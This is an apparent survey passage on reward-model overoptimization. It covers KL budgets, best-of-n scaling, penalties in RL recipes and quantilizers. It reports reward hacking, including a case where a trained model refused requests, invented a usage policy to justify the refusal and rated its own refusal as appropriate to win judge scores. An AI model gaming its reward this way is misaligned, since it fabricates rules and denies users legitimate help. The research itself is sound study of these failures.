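Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of people, so they measured the harm from optimizing a learned copy of that model instead of the model itself. They did not measure the difference between the labels and what people want, which they suggest in their online summary may be most of the difficulty in specifying a good objective. In their example, the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge. They also warn that reward models may make correlated errors. If the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, exploiting it raises both scores and appears in the experiment as an improvement.

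Something similar may have happened in the story-writing experiments. In one setting, when the policy reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues had a different model from the same family compare the best policies trained with the two kinds of judge. The kind of policy that the gold model had clearly favored won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which the researchers call inconclusive.

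Lambert describes an alternative that splits a set of preferences in half and trains a reward model on each half, one for optimization and the other for testing. This can detect errors specific to the comparisons in one half, but not a bias that runs through the whole dataset, such as labelers' preference for long answers.

There is much less evidence from human judges. Human ratings of InstructGPT models were highest at an intermediate KL coefficient, which is consistent with a peak, but they do not give a curve in nats. The later experiments by Wolf and colleagues, Raychev and colleagues, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a model in place of human judges. The last of these leaves human preferences and policy training to future work.

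Gao and colleagues' most serious warning is that their scaling laws might break down for models capable of adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. The models they tested were not capable enough to do this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, treats strategic behavior by capable policies, including how policies and their evaluators adapt to each other, as part of the same problem.

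Even without deliberate manipulation, these experiments can miss rare failures, just as a pool of scored samples can. If a badly overrated response comes up once in a million samples, best-of-60,000 will miss it 94% of the time, and the curve will not show what best-of-10-million would select.

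## Choosing the size of the budget

Researchers could locate the peaks in these experiments because they had a gold reward for every response. A developer with a new proxy usually has only the proxy's scores and the comparisons used to train it. How much of the choice of budget can the developer make from these data, and how much requires measuring the true reward?

### The most that K nats can gain

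Suppose the true reward r* is normally distributed under the reference policy, with mean m and standard deviation σ. Charge a price t for each nat. The penalized objective for r* cannot exceed its value at the optimum, which is t·log Z, and for a normal reward log Z = m/t + σ²/(2t²). Every policy therefore satisfies

E[r*] − t·K ≤ m + σ²/(2t)

and so its gain over the reference policy is at most

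t·K + σ²/(2t)

This holds for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = σ/√(2K), which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

A budget of 2 nats can raise the true reward by at most 2 standard deviations (2σ), and 8 nats by at most 4σ. For best-of-n, this means that going from 19 samples to 8,100 only doubles the limit. *From Curiosity to Caution* gives a slightly looser limit for best-of-n, σ√(2·log n). For n = 1,000, the first limit is 3.4σ and the looser one is 3.7σ, while selecting directly on the true reward gains 3.2σ if that reward is normally distributed.

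The proof doesn't depend on the proxy or the training method, so, as Mroueh stresses, a better algorithm cannot beat the limit. But the limit keeps rising with K because it also covers the case of a perfect proxy, so a stopping point has to be based on the proxy's errors.

### How much the comparisons can support

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive a limit from the amount of preference data. They assume a large set of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p, which here is a single number, not the reference policy. Someone chooses M pairs of responses to compare without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. The policy then uses the results to pick an admissible response.

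M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are admissible. The data reveal nothing about the others, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy finds the highest reward among the 2pM, and the average maximum of j normal rewards is at most σ√(2·log j) above the mean. Allowing for prompts where no compared response is admissible, and combining this with the KL limit, they get

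gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The factor p represents how much comparisons for one prompt apply to others. If p = 1, every comparison is relevant to every prompt. If p = 0.01, only one compared response in a hundred is a candidate answer to a given prompt.

They advise letting K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget gives up improvement that the data could support, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Since the number of samples n is roughly exp(K+1), it should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

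They also construct a case that comes close to the limit. Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses ranks them completely, and for large budgets a policy can use that ranking to gain about

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(p√(2M)) } )

Taking the square root of M halves its logarithm, so the two gains differ by a factor of at most about √2. The sample counts at which they level off are much further apart. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the upper limit stops rising at 13.3 nats, or 1.6 million samples, while the construction stops gaining at 6.7 nats, or 2,100 samples. With p = 0.01, the counts are 16,000 and 20. The theory therefore determines the budget only to within a factor of nearly 800 even when p is known, and the paper does not estimate p.

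### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each and formed 300 pairs per prompt. Their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 of the resulting comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with a pool of 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

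They modeled this peak reward as a constant plus a multiple of some function of M. In the main setting, with the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the fits were as follows.

| Function of M | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

R² is the share of the variation that the fit explains. The square-root-log form also fit clearly better than √M and M with larger proxies, with label noise that reversed about a third of the preferences, and with tilted policies instead of best-of-n. The evidence for strongly diminishing returns to data is good, at least in this setup.

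The evidence for the square root is weaker. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the difference between √(log M) and log M was not statistically significant in any of the four settings, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, the square root fitted significantly better. The two functions are nearly interchangeable over this range, since a straight line in log M reproduces √(log M) with an R² of about 0.998 at the ten dataset sizes in the main fit.

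The fits also describe the height of the peak, whereas a budget depends on its location. Best-of-8,192 uses 8.0 nats. If p were 1, the rule K = log M would set a larger budget than that for any dataset of more than about 3,000 comparisons, so the experiment could not have tested the rule on most of its proxies.

The experiment also did not isolate the amount of data. Each training update used 600 comparisons from two prompts, and each proxy made one pass through its data, so the smallest dataset gave one update and the largest gave 500 updates on 1,000 prompts. Some of the improvement may come from longer training or more varied prompts. The test prompts were new, so none of their responses had appeared in the comparisons. In the theory, such responses are complete unknowns, but a real reward model scores them by generalizing from similar text.

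### Plateau or decline

In the formula, the gain levels off once the budget exceeds what the data support, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it falls. The difference comes from the proxy in the theory, which is the average true reward given all the comparisons. Its average score under any policy equals that policy's average true reward, so raising the score can never lower the true reward. A response with no evidence behind it gets the overall mean. Ordinary reward models have no such guarantee and can overrate unfamiliar responses.

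Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out in *Whether or Where?* which proxy errors make the true reward level off and which make it decline. They assume that the true reward is bounded and that the proxy adds independent noise to it. With normal noise, the true reward under best-of-n keeps rising towards its maximum as n grows. With Laplace noise, whose tails fall off exponentially, it levels off. With heavier tails, such as those of a Student-t distribution, it eventually returns to the reference policy's average, because an extreme proxy score almost certainly comes from an extreme error. In that case, if a moderate n improves on the average at all, some finite n is best.

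Normally distributed noise can also be harmful if bad responses have noisier scores. Suppose half of all programs are correct. Correct ones score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. A correct program outscores an incorrect one 67% of the time, so the proxy is informative. But about one program in 80 scores above 4, and at a score of 4 incorrect programs outnumber correct ones six to one. Best-of-100 would usually return an incorrect program. Selection failed this way in one simulation in *Whether or Where?*, although the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

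Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the budget. Aminian and colleagues account for this in their measure of a proxy's error, which is the mean squared error over reference responses when the tilt is weak. As β falls, the measure gives more weight to large errors, until only the largest error counts.

### Finding the peak from true rewards

A developer who can measure the true reward on a sample of responses can calculate the best n directly. HedgeTune, the method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, starts from g(u), the average true reward of responses at proxy quantile u. The average true reward under best-of-n is the integral of g(u)·n·u^(n−1). Setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives

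∫₀¹ g(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

The paper's toy example has g(u) proportional to u¹²(1−u), which is highest at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. The average true reward is then proportional to

n / ( (n+12)(n+13) )

The average of g is highest at n = 12 and n = 13, which tie. With g scaled so that its maximum is 1, the average is 0.19 for the reference policy, 0.68 at the peak and 0.27 at n = 100.

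A similar condition applies to a penalized policy. As 1/β increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true and proxy rewards under the tilted policy. Lowering β therefore raises the average true reward as long as the two rewards are positively correlated among the tilted policy's responses. Reference samples are enough to estimate this covariance if they are scored with both rewards and reweighted by exp(r/β).

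HedgeTune finds a point where the slope is zero, which need not be a peak. In some of the paper's runs, the true reward fell or stayed flat at first and rose at larger n, so a zero slope could mark the worst choice. These runs also complicate the idea that n should grow with M. The researchers trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and overoptimization was more apparent with less data, as expected. But they also suggest that with a large dataset the errors may surface early, so the true reward declines from the start.

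#### How many true rewards it takes

Labeling takes the most resources. The HedgeTune experiments used gold scores for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, or about 10 million scores. The researchers propose a one-time calibration with a language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for routine use. The chosen n is then the best one by that model's scores, so it reflects any errors the model shares with the proxy.

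*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of best-of-n from only one observed reward per prompt, such as a user's rating of an answer that the reference policy has already given. The method weights each logged answer by its density ratio, which is n·u^(n−1) when no single answer is probable, and estimates u by drawing more answers from the reference policy and scoring them with the proxy.

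Reweighting alone reduces the effective sample size to the number of logged answers times (2n−1)/n², so 1,000 answers count as only about 31 at n = 64 and about 2 at n = 1,000. Schweisthal and colleagues reduce the noise by fitting a model that predicts the observed reward and using the weighted answers only to correct its errors. Their cautious rule picks the candidate n with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. With enough data, the chosen n is unlikely to be worse on average than the reference policy.

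*Whether or Where?* uses a simpler check on the top of the ranking. For prompts with 32 responses of known correctness, it tests whether the four highest-scoring responses are worse than the average response. If they are, it uses half of the data to set a cap on n and the other half to test the cap. In 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, failures at the top were rare, and all occurred in code generation. However, a pool of 32 responses cannot reveal a failure that begins at n = 1,000.

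The best n for the same proxy can also depend on what input the proxy is given. In another test, a reward model called Tulu scored 256 answers to each of 500 math problems. Accuracy peaked at n = 64 when the reward model was given both the question and the answer, and it did not decline significantly after that. When the reward model was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 percentage points by n = 256.

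### Coverage and pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a budget from two properties of the problem. One is ε, the proxy's root-mean-square error on reference responses. The other is coverage, C, the average density ratio of a good policy over its own responses. If 10% of reference responses are correct, a policy that samples only from those has C = 10. For rewards between 0 and R, best-of-n falls short of the good policy by at most a constant times

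R · C · log(R/ε) / n + ε·√n

The left-hand term is the loss from drawing too few samples to find a good response, and the right-hand term is the loss from proxy errors. Best-of-n makes each response at most n times as likely, so it can raise the mean squared error from ε² to at most nε².

Balancing the terms gives

n ≈ ( R · C · log(R/ε) / ε )^(2/3)

With R = 1, C = 10, ε = 0.01 and the unknown constants set to one, n is about 280, and the upper bound on the shortfall is a third of the reward's range. With ε = 0.1, n is about 38, and the bound exceeds the range, so it guarantees nothing. If the density ratio of the good policy never exceeds C, as in this pass/fail case, a sharper theorem gives n ≈ C·log(R/ε), which is 46 samples for ε = 0.01.

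These formulas imply a different relation between n and the amount of data. We can compare the formulas with the results of Aouad and colleagues if the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/M, a common rate in statistics.

| Basis for the budget | Growth of n | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit from M comparisons | M | 10 times as many samples |
| Construction that ranks √(2M) responses | √M | 3.2 times as many |
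| Coverage, general case | about M^(1/3) | a little over twice as many |
| Coverage, bounded density ratio | log M | a fixed number of extra samples |

The results rest on different assumptions, so they do not contradict each other. Huang and colleagues guard against the worst errors that have a given mean square, while Aouad and colleagues let the policy make the best possible use of the data. The rule that n should grow with the number of comparisons is, however, the most generous of several defensible rules.

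Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know in practice where overoptimization begins, especially for a single prompt. They therefore propose InferenceTimePessimism, a selection rule in which n no longer controls the optimization pressure. It accepts a response with a probability that rises linearly with the response's score above a cutoff, where the tilted policy would use an exponential. The rule comes from replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, whose coefficient caps the density ratio. Once n is large enough, more samples cannot push the selection beyond that cap.

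On grade-school math problems, with the language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% when the proxy had 1.4 billion parameters, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter proxy, the gains were 13.1% and 12.4%, respectively. Whether this n helps best-of-n therefore depends on the proxy. The pessimistic method gains almost as much as best-of-n when the proxy is good, but the comparison used its best coefficient for each case. In theory that coefficient depends on ε and C, so choosing it still requires information about the true reward.

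The comparison also depends on how success is measured. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n does better when judged by win rate than by average reward. For pass/fail rewards, average reward is a special case of win rate, which may be why the two methods often performed similarly on problems with right and wrong answers.

### Setting a budget before the true reward is known

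The proxy's scores alone cannot determine the best n. Two tasks could have identical scores, with the top-scoring 1% of responses excellent in one and worthless in the other. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers a stopping rule that uses only scores, but it is designed for cases where the scores separate correct from incorrect answers. The paper leaves for future work the case where incorrect answers score higher on average. Finding out which case applies requires checking some answers.

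A developer can still choose a provisional budget. Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n is flat near its peak, so starting somewhat below the peak loses little. The developer can then run best-of-n at a few values of n and have people judge only the responses it selects. This is still laborious, because if about half of the selected answers are correct, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two values of n takes roughly 4,400 judgments for each value.

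Such a test supports only the values of n that it covers. *Whether or Where?* proves that if two true rewards differ only on the top fraction δ of responses, their averages under best-of-n differ by at most the reward's range times

1 − (1−δ)ⁿ

Suppose the proxy badly overrates one response in 10,000. Best-of-64 returns such a response 0.6% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 10% of the time and best-of-10,000 about 63% of the time. A curve that rises up to n = 64 is therefore no evidence that n = 10,000 is safe. A larger preference dataset justifies a higher limit only after someone has tested the new proxy at that limit.

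## How reinforcement learning runs spend KL

We can calculate the K of best-of-n from n, and the K of the tilted policy from β and the rewards. The tilted policy is the optimum for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but training usually produces a different policy. It can also use far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in reward.

### Why a trained policy is not the tilted policy

Listing and reweighting every possible response is impossible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training instead repeatedly samples responses from the policy, scores them with a reward adjusted by a KL penalty, and updates the policy's weights. The result therefore depends on when the developers stop training. Gao and colleagues, who mostly trained without a penalty, stopped well short of the exact optimum.

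A trained policy can also change in ways that have nothing to do with reward. Suppose we sort responses into narrow bands by reward. The chain rule for KL then gives

K = divergence between bands + average divergence within bands

Divergence between bands comes from making some reward levels more common than before, and divergence within bands comes from favoring some responses over others with the same reward. Best-of-n and the tilted policy have almost no divergence within bands because their density ratios depend only on reward.

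For example, suppose training gives a policy the same rewards as best-of-16, which has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats from the reference policy. Suppose training also makes the policy start every answer with a phrase that the reference policy used one time in 20, regardless of the answer's quality. The phrase adds log 20, or 3.0 nats, which brings the total to 4.84 nats, equivalent to about 340 samples instead of 16.

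Pass/fail rewards allow a lot of this kind of drift. If 20% of the reference policy's programs pass their tests, the closest policy that always passes has a K of 1.61 nats. But when β is zero, every policy that always passes scores equally well, however far it has moved. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective then doesn't depend on the original model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers permits more drift in a model's language than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers.

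A model often drifts less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found a much smaller KL divergence from the original model after reinforcement learning, on both reasoning and other tasks. In one comparison, only 15 tokens changed rank after reinforcement learning, against 390 after fine-tuning. The drift is likely smaller because a policy that learns from its own samples tends to find the solutions closest to where it started, an explanation that the RLHF Book's lecture on regularization cites from the paper *RL's Razor*.

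A network may also lack the capacity to represent the tilted policy, which adjusts the probability of each response separately, because the network uses the same weights for all responses.

Training can even lower the reward, which tilting never does. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. When they rewarded only programs that passed every test, the pass rate on evaluation problems fell from 21.1% to 9.2%. No value of n matches this result, because best-of-n cannot do worse than a single sample on the reward it selects for.

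Rewarding the fraction of tests passed worked better, raising the pass rate to 25.7%. But the chance that at least one of 128 attempts would pass fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The researchers suggest that the trained model almost never produces some correct programs that the original model occasionally produced. Best-of-n can still find them because it samples from the original model.

### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n at equal KL

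In experiments by Gao and colleagues, gold scores both rose and fell more slowly per nat with PPO than with best-of-n. Their explanation is that best-of-n always searches near the reference policy, so K grows only with the log of n, whereas each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Without a penalty, K grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

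We would expect quadratic growth if the policy kept moving in much the same direction, because the square root of K would then rise steadily. If the steps pointed in random directions, K would grow only in proportion to their number. With quadratic growth, a run that reaches 2.5 nats after 100 steps reaches 10 nats after 200 and 40 nats after 400. These values convert to 32, 60,000 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ samples. A reported β is therefore of little use without the length of the run.

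PPO itself also discourages large changes from a recent version of the policy, which slows the growth of K even when β is zero. Gao and colleagues did not know why this restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score rather than against K. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger proxy gain at first to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. The closer match makes sense if much of the extra KL was drift unrelated to reward, which raises K but not the proxy score. It is therefore better to compare a reinforcement learning run with best-of-n by choosing the n that matches its mean proxy reward rather than its K. This only works when both methods use the same reward model.

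Gao and colleagues concluded that KL "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization" between different algorithms. They still found it useful within a single method because it gave smooth trends and consistent peaks.

#### Varying the penalty

They also trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies with several values of β, using a reward model of the same size. The gold score depended only on the K the policy reached. A penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but stopping an unpenalized run at the same K would have given the same score.

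The penalty raised the proxy score at a given K, as it should in theory, since the tilted policy has the highest possible proxy reward for its K. But the gold score did not measurably improve, so the penalty only widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

A later experiment is consistent with theirs. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models using other language models as judges, with a larger judge as the gold standard. They did not find that a KL penalty improved performance. If β mainly determines when a run stops, developers should report the K that the run reached.

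### The debate over 30 nats

Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (December 2022) started a long discussion on the AI Alignment Forum. Part of it was about whether reinforcement learning is more dangerous than filtering, which means drawing many samples and keeping the ones that score highly.

A commenter called davidad argued that reinforcement learning pushes a model to produce answers that look well reasoned without being coherent or accurate. Human raters reward answers that look well reasoned, and in ordinary text such answers also tend to be coherent and accurate. Filtering keeps this correlation because it selects from text the model already produces.

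Shlegeris replied that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads to the tilted policy, which also just reweights the model's existing answers. He saw no general reason why it would cause this problem more than best-of-n does, though he was uneasy about an argument that relied on the penalty.

Another commenter, LawrenceC, pointed out that people usually apply the two methods at very different strengths. Reinforcement learning often finds sentences 30 or more nats from the original model, but nobody will ever take the best of exp(30), or about 10¹³, samples. Filtering may therefore seem safer only because people do so little of it, as Erik Jenner had also suspected. LawrenceC added that "Best-of-exp(30) is not clearly safe either!"

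Jenner answered that 30 nats of reinforcement learning could still be worse than best-of-exp(30), because training might find a different way to get a high score. He gave the example of two correlated quantities, X and Y. Picking the sample with the highest X from 1,000 usually gives a high Y too, but training could raise the average of X without changing Y.

In this example, suppose the proxy score X and the true quality Y are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If X rises by 3.09, to what was its 99.9th percentile before training, and Y keeps its usual relation to X, then Y rises by 2.47 and K is 4.8 nats. If X rises by the same amount and Y doesn't change, K is 13.3 nats, because a high X with an ordinary Y was very rare before training. With 4.8 nats, training that left Y unchanged could raise X by only 1.85. Raising X without Y is therefore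 an inefficient way to gain proxy reward, and the tilted policy never does it, but a real run might if that is the easiest change for the network to make.

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, constructed a case where training for persuasiveness lowers the average truth score, even though selecting persuasive samples from the original model would raise it. Their model mixes the outputs of three components, which produce text meant to be both true and persuasive, only true, or only persuasive. Training can change only the mixing weights, which must sum to 1. If the component meant only to persuade is the most persuasive, training gives it all the weight, and the average truth score falls to zero.

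A small KL penalty would not prevent this, because the model cannot represent the tilted policy. Paul Christiano replied that with a penalty, this kind of mismatch can only come from such limits on capability. Without one, he said, the outcome depends on the details of gradient descent, though the two methods seemed quite similar to him in practice. Marks doubted that the example explained the overoptimization seen in experiments, since best-of-n overoptimizes too.

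Even when a model can represent the tilted policy, that policy can be less safe than filtering. LawrenceC imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one bad sentence with a reward of 100,000. Sampling only from sentences that score above 99 returns the bad one about once in 10,000 draws. The tilted policy returns it 2% of the time at β = 10,000 and 99.8% of the time at β = 5,000. At both values of β, the average reward of the ordinary sentences rises by less than 0.2 points, so no β improves them much without also selecting the bad sentence.

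Rohin Shah suspected that filtering has its own weakness, because it can reach high scores only by finding ever more extreme samples, for which the proxy may be unreliable. Reinforcement learning can instead change how a model produces its answers.

The results from Gao and colleagues support parts of both positions. Shlegeris cited their finding that proxy and gold scores have a similar relationship under reinforcement learning and best-of-n. LawrenceC noted that reinforcement learning has a much higher K at the same proxy score. Together, these suggest that at equal K, reinforcement learning is usually less optimized than best-of-n. But the best-of-n data stop at 10 nats, and testing the claim at 30 nats would require 10¹³ samples per prompt, which is infeasible.

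Averages can also hide the kind of solution that worried Jenner. When Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge that reasoned before scoring, the model learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that they supposedly violated, and assess its own refusal as appropriate. The gold-standard judge gave these answers high scores. On a public benchmark with a different judge, the model won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The original model presumably produces such answers so rarely that best-of-n would not select them at any practical n.

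### The effect of response length

The K of a whole response is the sum of the expected KL at each token, as *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves from the chain rule. Small changes at each token can therefore add up to a K that corresponds to a very large number of samples.

| Response length (tokens) | K at 0.01 nats per token | Equivalent number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 60,000 |
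| 10,000 | 100 | about 10⁴⁴ |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | about 10⁴³⁵ |

No computer could draw 10⁴³⁵ samples, so the last count has no physical meaning. A fixed limit per response also becomes stricter per token as responses get longer. A limit of 10 nats per response allows a 100,000-token response only 0.0001 nats per token on average. A limit of 0.01 nats per token has the opposite problem, because the total it allows grows with length.

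Reasoning models write long traces before they answer, and their K can be very large. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, measured how far several 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models had moved from an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model. DeepScaleR, a model trained with GRPO, had a K of 8.5 nats on questions about current events, about 20 on ethics questions and up to 346 on prompts chosen to elicit toxic text. These values are equivalent to between 13,000 and about 10¹⁵⁰ samples.

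These figures do not measure the KL of the reinforcement learning itself, because DeepScaleR's developers started from a model that had already learned to reason by imitating a larger one. That starting model was 12 to 357 nats from the same Qwen model, slightly farther than DeepScaleR was on every set of prompts. Even ordinary instruction tuning moved Qwen 9 to 23 nats from its base model, and 23 nats converts to tens of billions of samples.

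Kini and colleagues explain that the K of a reasoning model has two parts, the divergence of the trace and the average divergence of the answer given the trace. A large K can come almost entirely from the trace. Suppose the reference policy solves a math problem 20% of the time and training makes it always give the correct answer. If there is only one way to write that answer, the K of the answer alone is 1.61 nats, even if the divergence of the trace is hundreds of nats.

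For tasks with checkable answers, the pass rate gives a more useful sample count. In the experiment by Bagirov and colleagues, the successfully trained model passed 25.7% of the time in one attempt. The original model had a 54.1% chance of passing at least once in 128 attempts. By this measure, training was equivalent to drawing fewer than 128 samples from the original model and using the tests to pick one, whatever the training's K.

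K need not grow in proportion to response length, since reinforcement learning may change only a few tokens. Long responses also make K harder to measure. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) notes that the variance of a response's log density ratio grows with its length.

### Which recipes still use a penalty

A KL coefficient of 0.05 was common when developers trained mainly against learned reward models. *REBEL* (2024), for example, used it for several algorithms on Reddit summaries. Many developers now set the coefficient to zero when training for reasoning and tool use. According to the RLHF Book's lecture, the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no KL penalty, and Kimi K3's uses no reference policy. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for reasoning with tools, also sets the coefficient to zero, as Liu and colleagues did by default.

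Others keep a penalty for some tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented this.

We cannot convert a β of zero into a useful number of samples, because no finite n is certain to find the highest-scoring response. The K of a run with β = 0 depends on its length, learning rate and other settings, so we have to measure it.

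*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the KL penalty may be unnecessary when a program can check the answers, because there is no learned reward model to exploit. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computing power needed to run the reference policy. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found that a penalty helped a model stay factual and well calibrated but limited its gains in mathematics. The penalty becomes very large for tokens that the reference policy almost never uses, and new ways of reasoning may need those tokens.

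Automatic checks are still proxies, and can be poor ones. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated about 14,600 tasks to train agents that work in a computer terminal. A language model reviewed the tasks and classified 76% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 11% as leaking the answer. Training on the repaired tasks raised the score on one benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%. According to the RLHF Book's lecture, checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, but that depends on the quality of the checks.

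Ivison and colleagues set β to zero when training on responses of up to 65,536 tokens and 64 tool calls. In the lecture, one of the paper's co-authors says that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. *ARMOR* (2026) also found the penalty inadequate. The researchers trained a math model until just before its performance declined, then continued with various penalties for moving away from that point. None of these penalties kept training stable while also improving performance. Penalizing distance from the original base model made performance deteriorate quickly.

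Developers of agents now worry more about drift between the policy that generates the responses and the one in training. The two can differ slightly because the generating policy is a few updates old or runs on different software. Ivison and colleagues therefore ignore tokens for which the two policies differ too much. This can stabilize training, but it does not cap the total distance from the original model. If each update moved the policy by only 0.0001 nats, 500 updates in the same direction would bring K to about 25 nats, or roughly 200 billion samples.

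## What a KL limit guarantees and what it lets through

A KL limit applies only to an average over responses. Best-of-n also limits the density ratio of every individual response, which gives a much stronger guarantee against rare harm.

### Rare events under the two limits

Best-of-n can only return one of the n responses it draws. If the reference policy gives a harmful response with probability p, the chance that at least one of n draws is harmful is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, which is at most np. This bound holds no matter how much the reward model overrates harmful responses. If n is 64 and p is one in a million, best-of-n returns a harmful response at most 0.0064% of the time.

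Suppose instead that we know only that a policy has the same K as best-of-64, 3.17 nats. Let q be the probability that it gives a harmful response. The policy with the lowest K for a given q multiplies the probability of every harmful response by one factor and that of every other response by another, so

K ≥ q · log(q/p) + (1−q) · log( (1−q)/(1−p) )

When p is one in a million, the right-hand side reaches 3.17 nats at q = 0.27. A policy within the KL limit can therefore be harmful 27% of the time, more than 4,000 times as often as best-of-64.

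| Reference probability of harm | Most that best-of-64 allows | Most that 3.17 nats allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% | 56% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0064% | 27% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000064% | 18% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000000064% | 13% |

If the harm is a thousand times rarer, the best-of-64 limit is nearly a thousand times lower. The KL limit falls much more slowly because it depends on the log of p.

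The tilted policy can reach these limits. If the proxy scores the one-in-a-million harmful responses 12.8β above all the others, which is 0.64 points at β = 0.05, the tilted policy has a K of 3.17 nats and gives a harmful response 27% of the time. In LawrenceC's forum example, the tilted policy returned the one hugely overrated sentence 2% of the time at β = 10,000. Its K is 0.19 nats, the same as for best-of-2, but best-of-2 would return that sentence only about twice in a million answers.

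A developer who relied on K alone to guarantee that the probability of a one-in-a-million harm stays below 0.0064% would have to keep K under about 0.0002 nats. A normally distributed reward could then rise by at most 0.02 standard deviations, so optimizing would be almost pointless.

A KL limit protects the average true reward when that reward has no extreme values. The earlier limit of σ√(2K) on gains also applies to losses, because it holds for the negative of the true reward. At 3.17 nats, the average can fall by at most 2.5 standard deviations if the true reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. But if the true reward is 0 for every response except a one-in-a-million disaster with a reward of −1,000, the standard deviation is 1 and a policy at 3.17 nats can still lose 270 points on average, while best-of-64 can lose at most 0.064.

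Averaging K over prompts weakens the limit further, whereas the best-of-n cap holds on every prompt. A policy that is unchanged on 99% of prompts can diverge by 317 nats on each of the others and still average 3.17 nats.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the quantilizer, a design with a built-in density-ratio cap. It ranks possible actions by the proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction w of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. For a language model, this is the same as resampling until a response's proxy reward reaches a threshold, with acceptance rate w.

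No action becomes more than 1/w times as likely as it was, as Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves. The cost argument follows in one line. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative, Q the quantilizer and p the base distribution. Then

Σ Q(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/w) · Σ p(y) · c(y)

In the example from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost of at most 10 times the base distribution's, even if the designer does not know what the cost is. By the same argument, best-of-n has an expected cost of at most n times the reference policy's.

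Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this guarantee. A strategy that keeps every possible cost within 1/w times the base level must keep every density ratio within 1/w, since the cost might fall entirely on one action. A quantilizer gets the most proxy reward under that cap by giving the full ratio to the highest-scoring actions until the probability runs out.

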